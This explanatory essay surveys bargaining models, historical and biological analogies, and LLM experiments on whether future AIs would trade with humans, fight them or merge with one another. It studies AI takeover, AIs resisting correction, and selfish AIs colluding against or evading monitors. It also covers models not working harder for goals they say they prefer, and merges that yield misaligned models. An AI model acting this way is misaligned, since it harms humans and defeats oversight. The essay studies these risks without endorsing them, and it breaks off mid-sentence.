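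Trust is difficult because AIs are getting stronger. In this example with invented numbers, humans and AIs divide one pot of resources today and an equal pot in ten years. Humans would have a 70% chance of winning a war today, but only a 10% chance in ten years. A war today would destroy a fifth of both pots and give the winner the rest, so humans can expect 0.7 × 1.6 = 1.12 pots from fighting now. A war in ten years would destroy a fifth of the second pot, so humans could expect only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 pots from it, and the AIs would have no need to offer them more than that. Even if the AIs gave humans the whole first pot, humans would end up with only 1.08 pots, so they attack now.

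A deal that gave humans 1.2 and the AIs 0.8 would be better than war for both. But to keep it, the AIs would have to leave humans at least 0.2 of the second pot even though they could take nearly all of it. Goldstein notes that gradual changes in power leave more room for bargaining, while sudden jumps are more dangerous. Some deals would themselves shift power. For example, an AI that let humans install an off-switch would become weaker and might have to accept worse terms later.

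A war between humans and AIs may be hard to limit. Armies often stop at obvious places such as a coastline, and enemies may spare each other's cities because both have cities. AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory, so the two sides could have no such limits to agree on. Goldstein suggests giving AIs physical territory for this reason. He also recommends capping improvements in their abilities, investing more in measuring those abilities, and letting AIs take part in democratic politics.

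### What humans have to offer

Avoiding war doesn't guarantee humans a good deal, so Mohseni compares the peaceful deal with life before AI. In his model, humans get a share x of one unit of resources, and their payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s measures how much they can do with their resources. Before AI, humans had everything and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI raises s to 10, humans can reach the same payoff with a tenth of the resources, because 10 × 0.1 = 1. In general, they need a share of 1/s.

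An AI with capability κ produces κ units of whatever it wants from each unit of resources, as long as humans get enough to keep up the work and infrastructure it relies on. If they don't, it produces only a fraction θ of that. θ measures the AI's independence, from 0 if it can produce nothing without humans to 1 if it doesn't need them.

Suppose the AI doesn't care about humans. If it takes all the resources and loses their help, it produces θκ. If it leaves them a share x and keeps their help, it produces κ(1 − x). It is better off leaving them the share if κ(1 − x) is more than θκ, which means that x has to be less than 1 − θ. Humans need more than 1/s to be better off than before AI. A deal can therefore benefit both sides only if

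1/s < 1 − θ

A more capable AI gets proportionally more from both cooperating and going it alone, so capability does not affect which it prefers. With s = 10, exchange can be enough only while θ is below 0.9. This assumes that humans can keep up their work with a tenth of the resources or less. At θ = 0.7, the AI would give up as much as 30% of the resources to keep humans' help. At θ = 0.95, it would give up at most 5%, which leaves humans with a payoff of about 0.39.

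Even when a good deal is possible, humans may not get it. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power gives humans only enough to keep them working, or to make them prefer the deal to a conflict. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of parameter values in his model. A deal that benefited both sides existed in 62% of them, but the bargain benefited both in only 37% if the AI didn't care about humans. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

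Being needed also protects only people who are hard to replace. If an AI can buy the same work from several groups, they undercut each other until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls the computing that an AI depends on. This group remains as well off as before AI until θ passes 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about anyone. Everyone else already relies on the AI's goodwill at θ = 0.5. But the example assumes that everyone else has less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict. Without those assumptions, the gap between the groups disappears at θ = 0.5.

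Humans have a second kind of leverage if they can hurt the AI when talks fail. Let γ be the cost they can impose, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources and full cooperation. The condition then becomes

1/s < 1 − θ + γ

Once the AI is fully independent, only γ remains on the right-hand side. With s = 10, humans would have to be able to destroy more than 10% of the AI's potential output. Mohseni expects γ to shrink as AI improves. Damage that destroys 20% of an AI's potential output at κ = 10 destroys only 2% at κ = 100.

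But the share humans need may shrink as well. If s also rises from 10 to 100, humans need only 1% of the resources, and a threat to destroy 2% of the output could still protect that share. So whether humans keep enough leverage depends on whether the damage they can do falls faster than the share they need. Mohseni assumes leverage runs out as AI improves, but he doesn't derive this from the model.

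### Care in place of leverage

When humans have no leverage left, they depend on how much the AI cares about them. Mohseni calls this alignment and represents it as a weight α between 0 and 1. The AI maximizes (1 − α) times its own output plus α times the human payoff.

Consider a fully independent AI with nothing to fear from humans. Leaving them the share 1/s costs it κ/s of its own output and gives humans a payoff of 0.63. The AI comes out ahead only if α × 0.63 is more than (1 − α) × κ/s, so α has to be more than

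(κ/s) / (κ/s + 0.63)

| AI's capability κ | Minimum α if s stays at 10 | Minimum α if s rises with κ | Share humans need if s rises with κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 1% |

In the second column, the AI gets better at turning resources into whatever it wants, while humans get no better at using theirs. The AI gives up more and more output for each bit of land it leaves them, so the minimum amount it has to care about them keeps rising. In the third column, s always equals κ, so humans need less land each time the AI finds a better use for it, and the minimum stays at about 0.61.

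The formula gives the least alignment that could be enough under any way of bargaining. If the AI has all the bargaining power, the figures in the second column rise to 0.21, 0.73 and 0.96. The numbers also depend on the units used for the two payoffs, so an α of 0.94 doesn't mean that an AI is 94% aligned in any everyday sense. Mohseni's main claim, which doesn't depend on the units, is that the alignment humans need approaches perfection as extra resources become worth more and more to the AI relative to their worth to humans.

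Partial alignment can even make a bargain harder to keep. In a two-stage version of the model, humans can halt AI development after the first stage if they expect a worse deal in the second. In one example, the AI becomes 50 times as capable between the stages. If it doesn't care about humans at all, they halt in 65% of the possible second stages even though some deal would have been better for both sides. If α is 0.8, this rises to 86%, because the AI gives humans more in the first stage and they have more to lose by continuing. These wasteful halts disappear once α is above about 0.995. They would also disappear if the AI could commit in advance to giving humans a certain share in the second stage, and Mohseni recommends building ways for AIs to make such commitments while humans can still halt development.

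### Satiable goals and AIs that leave humans alone

The need for near-perfect alignment depends on AIs wanting ever more resources. An AI that wanted only a million paperclips would lose nothing by leaving humans the resources it didn't need. Mohseni accepts this, and looked separately at cases where the AI needs humans very little and bargains well, and humans would lose a lot in a conflict. The typical α required was 0.98 if the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, but only 0.51 if it didn't. He sees making AIs' goals satiable as one of the tasks to finish while humans still have leverage.

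Mohseni doubts that growth alone will solve the problem. There is a limit to how far technology can reduce the land, food and energy a person needs, while an AI with an open-ended goal can use anything it gets. If s stopped rising while κ kept growing, the third column of the table would start to look like the second.

Modest goals may also not be enough if humans want to be able to correct the AI, because a correction could change its goal, which gives it a reason to resist. Suppose the ability to correct the AI accounts for 30% of what humans value, and the AI has all the bargaining power and would otherwise reach its goal completely. If humans would correct it with a probability of 10%, it accepts their oversight only if α is at least 0.25. If the probability is 90%, α must be at least 0.75. The more likely humans are to correct the AI, the more it has to care about them to accept oversight.

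An AI that doesn't need humans might also leave them alone. If it can get all it wants without touching anything they have, they lose nothing when bargaining fails. Mohseni agrees, although the two sides would no longer benefit each other. He thinks this case is unlikely if the AI's goals are insatiable, since it would then want human land and energy too. It could get them without starting a war, by outbidding people.

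But an AI that outbids people has to pay someone. Suppose a field earns its human owner $500 a year from wheat, and an AI offers $5,000 a year to put solar panels on it. The owner becomes richer, while people who own no land pay more for bread. Assadi expects humans to live on what they own, and in that world rising prices for land and energy would make many of them rich. So the harm from outbidding depends on how widely humans share ownership, and on whether the AI keeps paying when it could take the field.

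### When the AIs are many

Most of Mohseni's results treat the AIs as one party. Salib and Goldstein do the same, and suggest that this may be accurate, because the first AI of this kind could exist in millions of copies with the same goal. Goldstein thinks his account of war applies equally to one AI, many copies of it, or a union of different AIs. He describes how AIs might learn to act together, first through strikes and joint research, and later through a tax-funded police force that protects AIs. These AIs would stay separate, but their law would exist for their own protection.

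If the AIs do not act together, they might compete for human partners. Mohseni finds that this competition raises the human share only up to 1 − θ, where the winning AI gains nothing from the partnership. If θ is 0.95, even a thousand competing AIs would offer humans at most 5% of the resources. Competition gives humans the full value of their help, but that value still falls to zero as AIs become able to do without it.

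Having many AIs may make more of a difference to what an attacker stands to lose. Threats from humans matter less as AIs become more capable, but threats from other AIs don't necessarily, because the AIs making them become more capable too. Other AIs may have a reason to make such threats under the argument about precedent, since an AI that saw humans robbed might fear being next.

Mohseni objects that institutions still depend on whoever enforces them. If AIs remain tools, humans without power depend on the goodwill of the people who control the AIs. If AIs are independent, the law needs an enforcer to keep protecting humans who have lost their leverage. He thinks this enforcer would be either another AI, whose care for humans then matters, or a constraint built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. An AI that punished robbers only to protect its own property would fit neither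 description. Much of his disagreement with Assadi depends on whether such an AI would protect humans too.

Competition can also favor AIs that care less about humans. Mohseni supposes that AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Some leave humans 10% of what they have, and others leave nothing. The selfish ones spread unless penalties take at least 10% of their resources on average. These penalties include developers retiring a bad model and customers leaving it. If monitors catch 30% of the selfish AIs and take half the resources of each one they catch, the average loss is 15%, and the selfish AIs die out. If monitors catch only 15%, the average loss is 7.5%, and the selfish AIs take over.

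If the monitors are AIs from the same population, the number of selfish AIs also matters. Suppose the monitors would catch 30% if nearly all AIs were honest, but selfish AIs don't report each other. The selfish AIs then die out if they start with less than a third of the resources, and take over if they start with more. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

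AIs that care about humans may also leave it to other AIs to help them, since each wants humans to do well but would rather another AI gave up the resources. In Mohseni's model, the most caring AIs give first and therefore grow more slowly. If any AI with resources cares too little, the human share eventually falls to the level humans had before AI, or below it, even if another AI is very well aligned.

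Merging could solve this problem. Suppose there are three fully independent AIs with equal resources, each with α = 0.5 and κ = 10, and that s = 10. If they decide separately, none of them gives humans anything, because an AI loses as much from even the first gift as it gains from humans being better off. If they merge and give their three goals equal weight, the merged agent loses no more from a gift than a separate AI would, but the benefit to humans counts three times because all three goals include human welfare. The merged agent gives humans about 11% of the resources, slightly more than the 10% they need. Each of the three original goals is also better satisfied than it was before the merger, so all three AIs have a reason to agree to it.

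The three AIs could get the same result without merging if they could make a binding agreement to give together. If none of them cared about humans, a merger would only remove the rivals that might have bid for human help or punished an attack on humans.

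## History and biology: when separate powers unite and whom they leave out

In the bargaining models, the modeler decides how much power each side has. History and biology offer evidence on how power spreads, why separate parties unite, and what happens to the weaker parties around them. But none of those parties could copy themselves exactly or pass on everything they had learned, as AIs may be able to do.

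### How power has been distributed

Barnett notes that wealth among people, revenue among companies and power among nations today all look something like a Pareto distribution, in which a few parties are very large and most are small. One party seldom has more than 80% of the total. Barnett therefore thinks it unlikely that one AI, or one united group of AIs, could easily take over the world.

Suppose 200 countries are ranked by power, and the second is half as powerful as the first, the third is a third as powerful, and so on. The first then has about 17% of all power. It would have more than 80% if each country's power were instead divided by the cube of its rank, making the first eight times as powerful as the second and 27 times as powerful as the third.

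One of Barnett's critics asked why the power of different species shouldn't count too. Humans and their livestock make up about 96% of all mammals by weight, according to *The Biomass Distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018). Human dominance over other mammals seems a fair comparison for what AIs might do to humans, but it provides little evidence about whether AIs would merge, because humans rose to dominance while competing and fighting among themselves.

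The answer also depends on where one draws the boundary. In China, the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals between 230 and 221 BC and took all their territory. In most countries today, one government controls nearly all the armed force, and people and companies keep their own wealth under its protection. Two of Barnett's three comparisons therefore describe life under a strong enforcer, and he would need to say who would enforce the law among AIs.

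Copying could also make small advantages last. Suppose two groups of AIs start out equal, but one doubles its resources every ten months and the other every twelve. After ten years, the first has four times as much as the second, or 80% of the total. Companies rarely keep such a lead for long, because they get harder to manage as they grow and because rivals learn their methods. Copies of an AI might be easier to manage, though rivals could still learn from them.

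Another difficulty is that an AI society might change much faster than a human one. If property owners face a 1% chance each year of losing everything in a war or revolution, their chance of keeping their property for 50 years is about 61%. If AIs packed ten years of events into each calendar year, that chance would fall below 1%. Barnett replied that wars don't seem to have become more frequent as economic growth sped up, and that AIs may give up speed to make better decisions. His critic answered that past growth didn't make people think ten times as fast.

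### Unions by agreement

The American states agreed on a closer union in 1787 partly because their first one couldn't pay its debts. Congress could ask the states for money but couldn't tax anyone. Major changes needed the consent of all thirteen states, so Rhode Island was able to block a proposed import duty in 1782. In *Peace Pact*, David Hendrickson (2003) stresses another motive, the fear that separate states would fight each other as European states did.

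The new constitution took effect once nine states had ratified it, so one state could no longer stop the rest. Rhode Island held out until May 1790 and joined days after the Senate voted to cut off trade with it. Millidge expects something similar among AIs if minds lose more and more by staying out of a growing coalition.

The American states kept their own laws and courts, and each got two senators, a right no state can lose without its consent. Their interests also continued to differ. Eleven states tried to leave in 1860 and 1861, and the war that followed killed more than 600,000 people.

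Nearly 700,000 enslaved people lived in the United States in 1790, and they had no say in the union. The Constitution counted three-fifths of them when allotting seats in the House of Representatives, which gave more power to the states that enslaved them. A union can therefore count people without giving any weight to what they want.

England and Scotland had shared a monarch for a century when they merged their parliaments in 1707. England wanted to stop Scotland from choosing a different monarch, and had threatened to block major Scottish exports. Many rich Scots had lost money on a failed colony in Panama, and the treaty compensated them. Scotland kept its own law, courts and church. In 2014, Scots voted on whether to leave, and 55% chose to stay.

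Daimler-Benz and Chrysler called their 1998 combination a merger of equals. Two years later, Daimler's chief executive, Jürgen Schrempp, told the *Financial Times* that he had always meant Chrysler to become a division. Daimler sold most of Chrysler in 2007 for a fraction of what it had paid. Although Chrysler's shareholders could inspect Daimler's accounts, they could not see what Schrempp intended. AIs that could inspect each other's goals might avoid this problem.

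In all three cases, the parties combined institutions or assets, but their members still wanted different things. The founders of the United States could not make their grandchildren share their goals. AIs that can copy a goal exactly could remove this obstacle, so the lack of full unity in human unions is only weak evidence that AI unions would also lack it.

### Rivals who divided up the weak

Hanson hopes that the law that keeps the peace among AIs will also protect humans. A reader who agreed with Dai compared this hope to that of a Native American prophet who expects his people to benefit from whatever laws keep the peace among Europeans. The reader pointed out that European powers fought each other constantly yet still divided up much of the world.

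In 1884 and 1885, delegates from fourteen countries met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming African coasts. They invited no African rulers. *It Didn't Happen at Berlin* (Simon Katzenellenbogen, 1996) points out that governments settled most of Africa's borders in separate deals, many of them later, rather than at the conference, as the popular story has it. Britain and France nearly went to war in 1898 over Fashoda, in what is now South Sudan, but the main colonial powers did not fight each other until 1914, after they had divided most of the continent.

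Europeans also made contracts with African rulers, and used these contracts largely to support their claims against rival Europeans. In 1888 Lobengula, king of the Ndebele in what is now Zimbabwe, granted mining rights to agents of the businessman Cecil Rhodes in return for rifles and £100 a month. Rhodes used the grant to get a royal charter for his company, which invaded Lobengula's kingdom in 1893.

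Some weaker states kept their independence. Ethiopia bought modern weapons from Europeans, defeated an Italian army in 1896 and stayed independent until Italy invaded again in 1935. Siam, now Thailand, lost territory but survived, partly because Britain and France wanted a buffer between their colonies. Competition among stronger states helped both countries, but Ethiopia also needed an army that could win, and Siam needed a useful location.

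Barnett thinks colonialism is a poor comparison because it was closer to war between societies with separate legal systems and little shared history, whereas AIs will inherit human institutions. He also thinks that colonizing Africa probably didn't pay, and that Europeans would have done better to trade. Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback partly support him in *Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire* (1986), where they found that British taxpayers bore heavy costs for the empire and that, after the 1880s, investors in it generally earned no more than they could have at home. But some people profited while others paid, so poor overall returns did not stop the conquests. AIs with fewer conflicts of interest might avoid such waste, or they might choose only the conquests that pay.

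The Cherokees are a harder case for Barnett, because they tried to live under shared law. They had treaties with the United States, a written constitution and a newspaper, and the Supreme Court sided with them against Georgia in 1832. The army drove them out in 1838 anyway, and thousands died.

*The case for AI property rights* blames the Cherokee removal on racist ideology and the government's failure to keep settlers off Cherokee land. Assadi argues that the removal hurt Americans too, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and the later wars cost more. Claudio Saunt (2020), in *Unworthy Republic*, puts more weight on the profit sought by planters, who wanted the land for cotton, and by the northern investors who financed them. Either way, white Americans did not conclude that their own farms would be next. The distinction between them and the Cherokee was clear enough that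 their own property stayed secure.

Assadi adds that conquerors rarely take everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule until 1948. Tasmania is the clearest case he knows of conquerors benefiting from taking everything. He says that British colonists found no authorities there to negotiate with. Henry Reynolds argues in *Fate of a Free People* (1995) that the surviving Tasmanians did negotiate an end to the war, and that the colonists broke the agreement. Assadi also writes that the Tasmanians died out, but their descendants still live on the island.

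### Taking from producers and taking from owners

Assadi's main evidence that expropriation ruins the expropriators comes from Russia. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation, seized food from peasants and banned private trade. Trotsky later recalled Lenin predicting that socialism would prevail within six months and make Russia the greatest state in the world. The economy collapsed instead, and Lenin retreated from these policies.

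In *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison (2011) estimate that Russian income per person fell in these years to less than half its 1913 level. They call the period the deepest economic trauma of Russia's twentieth century. But Russia was also fighting a civil war under a foreign blockade, so expropriation explains only part of the fall.

From 1921, Lenin let peasants pay a fixed tax and once again sell the rest of their crop, which gave them a reason to plant more. But the old landlords never got their estates back, and the government never resumed payments on the tsar's bonds. Farm output still came close to its prewar level within a few years, because the Bolsheviks needed the peasants' labor but not the landlords. In Assadi's forecast, humans live on what they own and do no work, so they are more like the landlords.

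After the Second World War, Japan's government, under American occupation, made landlords sell more than a third of the country's farmland at prices that inflation soon made trivial. The buyers were the tenants who already worked the land, and the limits of the reform were clear to everyone. Farm output grew in the following years, and other property stayed secure.

Later events in Russia support Assadi better. Peasants had helped to seize the landlords' estates in 1917, and by the early 1930s Stalin had forced most of them onto collective farms. He then had many of the revolution's Bolshevik leaders shot. People who take part in an expropriation may well be the next victims, but the peasants did not foresee this, or feared it less than they wanted the land. Assadi's argument requires AIs to see further ahead than the peasants did.

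### What became of the mitochondrion

Biological mergers have gone further than any human union. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of the energy in animal cells, descend from free-living bacteria. More than a billion years ago, one of these bacteria began living inside an archaeon, another kind of microbe, and the two became a single organism.

Záhonová, Doležal and colleagues (2026), in *Phylogenetic ancestry of Metamonada proteins points to a common origin of mitochondria*, tested whether some organisms got their mitochondria from a different bacterium than others did. They studied metamonads, single-celled organisms with shrunken mitochondria or none. Of 87 groups of proteins linked to the shrunken mitochondria, 14 came from the same family of bacteria as ordinary mitochondria. This fits a single merger in the ancestry of all complex cells.

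The bacterium did not stay an equal partner. Most of its genes disappeared or moved to the host's nucleus. A mitochondrion contains more than 1,000 different proteins, and *Origin and evolution of mitochondrial inner membrane composition* reports that mitochondrial DNA encodes only about 1% of them. The two may have been unequal from the start. *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes* presents evidence that the host had already developed many features of complex cells, although other biologists think the merger set off that development.

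The partner can also disappear. Novák, Treitli and colleagues found no trace of mitochondria in three species of oxymonads, a kind of metamonad that lives in animal guts. They date the loss to about 100 million years ago (*Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria*, 2023).

Mitochondria need oxygen for most of the energy they supply, and a gut has little oxygen. Their other vital function is building the iron-sulfur clusters that many proteins need. The ancestors of one oxymonad acquired genes for building these clusters from other bacteria. According to *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata*, they probably did so before they lost the mitochondrion, because a close relative has both the genes and a mitochondrion. Záhonová and colleagues found no genes in oxymonads that they could trace to the mitochondrion's ancestors.

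Mohseni compares this case to that of American horses and mules, whose number fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960 as tractors and cars replaced them. He argues that very unequal partnerships last only if the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. If AIs controlled human reproduction, humans would be in the position of cattle, which are numerous but live on their owners' terms.

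Nearly all complex cells still have mitochondria, however, so a partner that is hard to replace can last for a very long time. The oxymonads lost theirs after one function of mitochondria became less useful and they had acquired a substitute for the other by chance. AIs, by contrast, could look for substitutes for human work on purpose.

### Copies, cells and cheats

The mitochondrion's ancestor and its host were only distantly related and had different abilities. The cells of an animal's body are closely related, so they are a better comparison for copies of one AI. *Evolutionary Connectionism* notes that dissimilar partners unite mainly to combine different functions, while similar ones unite mainly for economies of scale.

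Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, explains why relatedness matters. Suppose a cell can give up two offspring to help other cells have three more. If the cells are genetically identical, its genes gain, because three copies replace two. If the cells it helps share only half of its genes, the three extra offspring count as 1.5, and evolution favors cells that don't help. Cells that descend from a single cell start out genetically identical, so they begin with no conflict of interest.

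A little less relatedness seems to make a big difference. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022) report in *Multicellularity in animals* that multicellular organisms evolved at least 25 times, but complex bodies, with several types of cell that never reproduce, evolved only where the cells were clones produced by cell division. In one species of slime mold, the cells that come together have an average relatedness of 0.98, yet some still cheat by becoming spores more often than their share. Slime molds, which Millidge uses as a model for minds that join and separate, still unite only part of the time.

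AI copies may be less united than cloned cells. Evolution favors a gene that helps its copies, whichever cell they are in, but an AI's goal can refer to the AI itself. Two copies that each want to own the most paperclips would compete despite having identical goals. Barnett raises this possibility and expects developers to train copies differently for different jobs.

A group of AIs could also stay united in a way that bodies can't, by replacing all its copies every night with copies of one it had checked. Most animals have a similar reset only once a generation, when they start from a single cell, which separates selfish mutants from the cooperating cells they exploit. The group could also train the checked copy on what all the others had learned, whereas an animal's offspring inherit almost nothing that the parent learned. Such resets may not always be necessary, since Howe and colleagues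 describe flatworms that have reproduced in laboratories for decades only by splitting.

A copy that escaped the reset would be dangerous. Most cancers die with the body they grow in, so they have little time to evolve. A few spread between animals, including one in dogs that has evolved ways to evade the immune system. An AI copy that could move to another company's servers would be more like the cancers that spread between animals.

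### Whether selection favors variety

Millidge doubts that competition leads to a single winner. In a December 2025 talk, he pointed to plankton, which compete fiercely in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere, yet include a huge number of species. One reason is that others can target a strategy once it becomes common. Suppose a strategy earns 20% more than its rivals when it is rare, and its advantage falls by 4 percentage points for every tenth of the population that adopts it. The advantage disappears once half the population uses it, so rarer strategies survive.

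Millidge compares this to coalitions that form against whoever is getting too strong. He notes that an AI can be stronger than any other and still be weaker than all the others together. He thinks human kindness and fairness came from competition between groups, because groups that cooperated and punished cheats beat groups that didn't. AIs might develop similar values if they have roughly equal power, meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved.

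But selection for variety protects strategies rather than their owners. A plankton cell can't turn into another species when its own way of life stops working, but an AI could copy a rare strategy and run it alongside its old one, so a single owner might end up with all the strategies. Variety among AIs also doesn't guarantee a place for humans, just as plankton are diverse today even though many of their species have gone extinct.

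Dai, by contrast, suggests that groups with uniform values may outcompete mixed ones because they coordinate better. Critch used this idea in a story about two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a business subculture cares only about production and power. Because its members share a simple goal, they cooperate easily across borders. People in both cultures invest in them to gain influence, and the subculture eventually takes over.

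The AI researcher Paul Christiano asked why a culture's members would cooperate. An American manufacturer that gives its methods to a Chinese one for free loses money, even if both care only about production. He also thought a culture could give everyone alive a good life with a small part of its initial wealth, and that doing so would hardly slow it down.

This depends on whether the cost recurs. A culture that gives up 1% of its wealth once stays 1% behind a rival that started equally rich and grows at the same rate. If it gives up 1% every year, the rival is about 65% richer after 50 years and about 150 times as rich after 500.

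Past societies often lost by insisting on uniformity. After Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France in 1685, well over 100,000 Protestants fled, many with valuable skills. Erik Hornung (2014), in *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology*, found that a century later, Prussian textile workshops were more productive in towns where more of these refugees had settled. Millidge attributes the success of liberal societies to letting people with different beliefs work together. But France could not keep the Protestants' skills without keeping the Protestants. AIs that can copy a skill without copying its owner's goals would not face this choice, so history may understate how well a uniform group of AIs would do.

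### Parts inside a larger whole

In October 2025, Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, discussed these questions with the pseudonymous AI safety organizer plex, who argued that worlds with many AIs are unstable because an agent that plans further ahead can steer towards situations that give it even more control. He added that AIs that use fewer resources on humans would slowly outgrow the others. If a rule required every AI to support 100,000 humans, he expected competing AIs to do it with as few resources as possible.

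Tang answered with the example of the mitochondrion, which arguably keeps some agency inside the cell. She described research suggesting that such a union can look like one agent from outside but many from within. She proposed AIs that each serve one community and have limited goals, with larger groups settling what smaller ones can't. In her view, humans and their tools would together form the superintelligence, making a separate one unnecessary.

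He replied that a larger agent that ignored its human parts would beat one that consulted them. The biology gives both sides some support. Mitochondria have lasted, as Tang says, but they control about 1% of their proteins, and they disappeared where the host could do without them. Few people would accept that as a model for human freedom, and plex doubted that anyone alive today would.

They agreed that a lasting system needs some way to stop members that break its rules. For plex, this means that AIs firmly committed to protecting people unite against any that are not. He worried that without such a commitment, cheating would be easy to hide and would take a lot of effort to detect.

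Tang thought rules could hold if enough of the main players backed them, citing Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. He said governments committed to limits before alternatives were ready, which pushed companies to develop them. One objection was that replacing Freon had cost little, and that no one had ever held back a technology as valuable as AI. The record partly supports both accounts. In 1987, governments agreed only to halve production of such chemicals by the end of the 1990s. As substitutes improved, they moved to a near-total ban, which took effect in rich countries in 1996. By the same logic, a limit on AIs' goals would be easiest to keep if AIs with limited goals earned nearly as much as those without, but plex expected them to earn much less.

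## Experiments: can present AI systems combine goals, keep deals and follow rules?

Tang and plex disagreed about AIs that nobody has built, but researchers can already test parts of the dispute on large language models, the text-generating systems behind most of today's AI agents. A merger requires goals stable enough to combine and a way to combine them. To live under a shared law, agents must keep agreements and react to penalties.

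### Whether models have goals to combine

The mergers Dai describes start from two utility functions. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues looked for such functions in 23 models. They listed 500 outcomes, such as getting a parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred. For each model, they then assigned the outcomes the utilities that best fitted its answers, and checked how well these utilities predicted its other answers.

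The predictions were more accurate for more capable models. The largest models had circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) in fewer than 1% of the triples sampled. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. When they could answer freely, for example about which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

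Some of these findings favor the merger forecast. Different models' utilities became more alike as the models became more capable, probably because developers train them on much of the same data. AIs with nearly the same goals have little to bargain over. When outcomes were quantities, such as numbers of lives, utility often rose with the logarithm of the quantity, so each extra unit added less utility than the one before. A weighted sum works well for such goals because a successor can divide resources between them without a lottery.

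However, larger models were more averse than smaller ones to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. An AI with this aversion might resist rewriting its goal for a merger, although it would lose less if the new goal kept part of the old one.

The preferences looked less orderly in later tests. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that a utility function can fit a fixed list of choices without predicting how a model will choose in new cases. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes from the earlier study, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A better version should never be chosen less often than a worse one. For example, a model that would rather save 50 people than protect a forest should also rather save 100 people than protect that forest.

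Across 16 setups, the order held in only 59.5% of cases on average. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 80.1% with reasoning on. Larger models didn't reliably do better. With reasoning on, the middle-sized GPT-5.4 scored 74.3% and the largest 58.6%. Reasoning before answering raised the score in five of the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested with and without it.

The test is strict, because one small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure, and most of the curves did rise overall. But when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time, so confusion about which version is better doesn't explain the failures. The failures were most common on religion and personal freedom, where people also disagree.

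A model's trade-offs also depend on the task it is doing. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, gave five models the same choices while they wrote a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task. The models ranked broad types of outcome in much the same order each time. But the rate at which they would trade one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5.

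A weighted sum depends on these rates. Suppose an AI treats one hospital as worth four schools when it writes an essay and ten schools when it writes a video script. A merger partner would not know which rate to build into the successor, and each side would want to measure the other's goal in whichever setting suited it best. But a model that writes a Reddit post may be imitating Reddit users. The shift would then come from the assignment and may reveal little about the model's own goals.

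Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether stated preferences motivate models. They first fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted about 94% of held-out choices. Then they gave the models writing and translation tasks, framed as a competition. If the model's work won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the work without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

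The judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models could have done better work, because when Zhou and Ackerman urged them to try hard, the judges preferred the result 77% of the time. Perhaps the models didn't believe in the sponsor. The outcomes also concerned religions, animals, countries and policies, not anything the models would own.

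This result is a problem for both forecasts. If an AI's stated preferences don't guide its work, it is unclear what goal it would bring to a merger. Assadi expects AIs to leave human property alone because they want to keep their own. But an AI that doesn't work harder for something it ranks highly may not fear losing it either. AIs that developers train to pursue long projects may have firmer goals than these models.

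### What weight merging combines

The simplest way to merge two networks is to average their weights. If a weight is 0.2 in one network and 0.6 in the other, it becomes 0.4. This usually works only if both networks started from the same base model, because otherwise the weight in a given position may have a different function in each.

Task arithmetic is a variation on this. Engineers subtract the base model's weights from those of a version with extra training, and treat the difference as what the training added. They can then add the differences from several versions to the base model. Suppose a weight is 0.5 in the base model, 0.7 after training in mathematics and 0.4 after training in French. The differences are +0.2 and −0.1, so the merged weight is 0.6. Many experiments merge only adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to an unchanged base model.

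Dai cited this practice to dispute Barnett's claim that current AIs cannot merge. Barnett doubted that it reliably combines two agents' values. Recent experiments give some support to each position.

Dai's best evidence comes from *Merge and Guide* (2025). Its experiments steer what a language model writes using value models, which are networks that score text by how well it serves some aim. One can serve several aims at once by running several value models and taking a weighted average of their scores. Merging the weights of the value models into a single network gave nearly the same results. This resembles Dai's proposal that AIs isolate the parts of their networks that encode their goals and combine only those. But engineers built these value models as separate networks from the start, and nobody has shown that a chatbot's goals can be separated so easily from the rest of its network.

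Results for whole behaviors are mixed. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that a blend of two models often scores higher on overall measures of human preference than either model alone. But *AlignMerge* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which common merging methods combined individually safe models into a highly misaligned one.

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, measured how much misalignment remains after a merge. They used adapters that other researchers had trained on bad medical or risky financial advice. Models with these adapters also give harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine or finance. Zhou and Rodolà merged one such adapter with either a harmless adapter or another misaligned one, then counted the harmful answers to unrelated questions. The table shows how much of this broad misalignment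 remained in two base models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, compared with what the misaligned adapters had produced before the merge.

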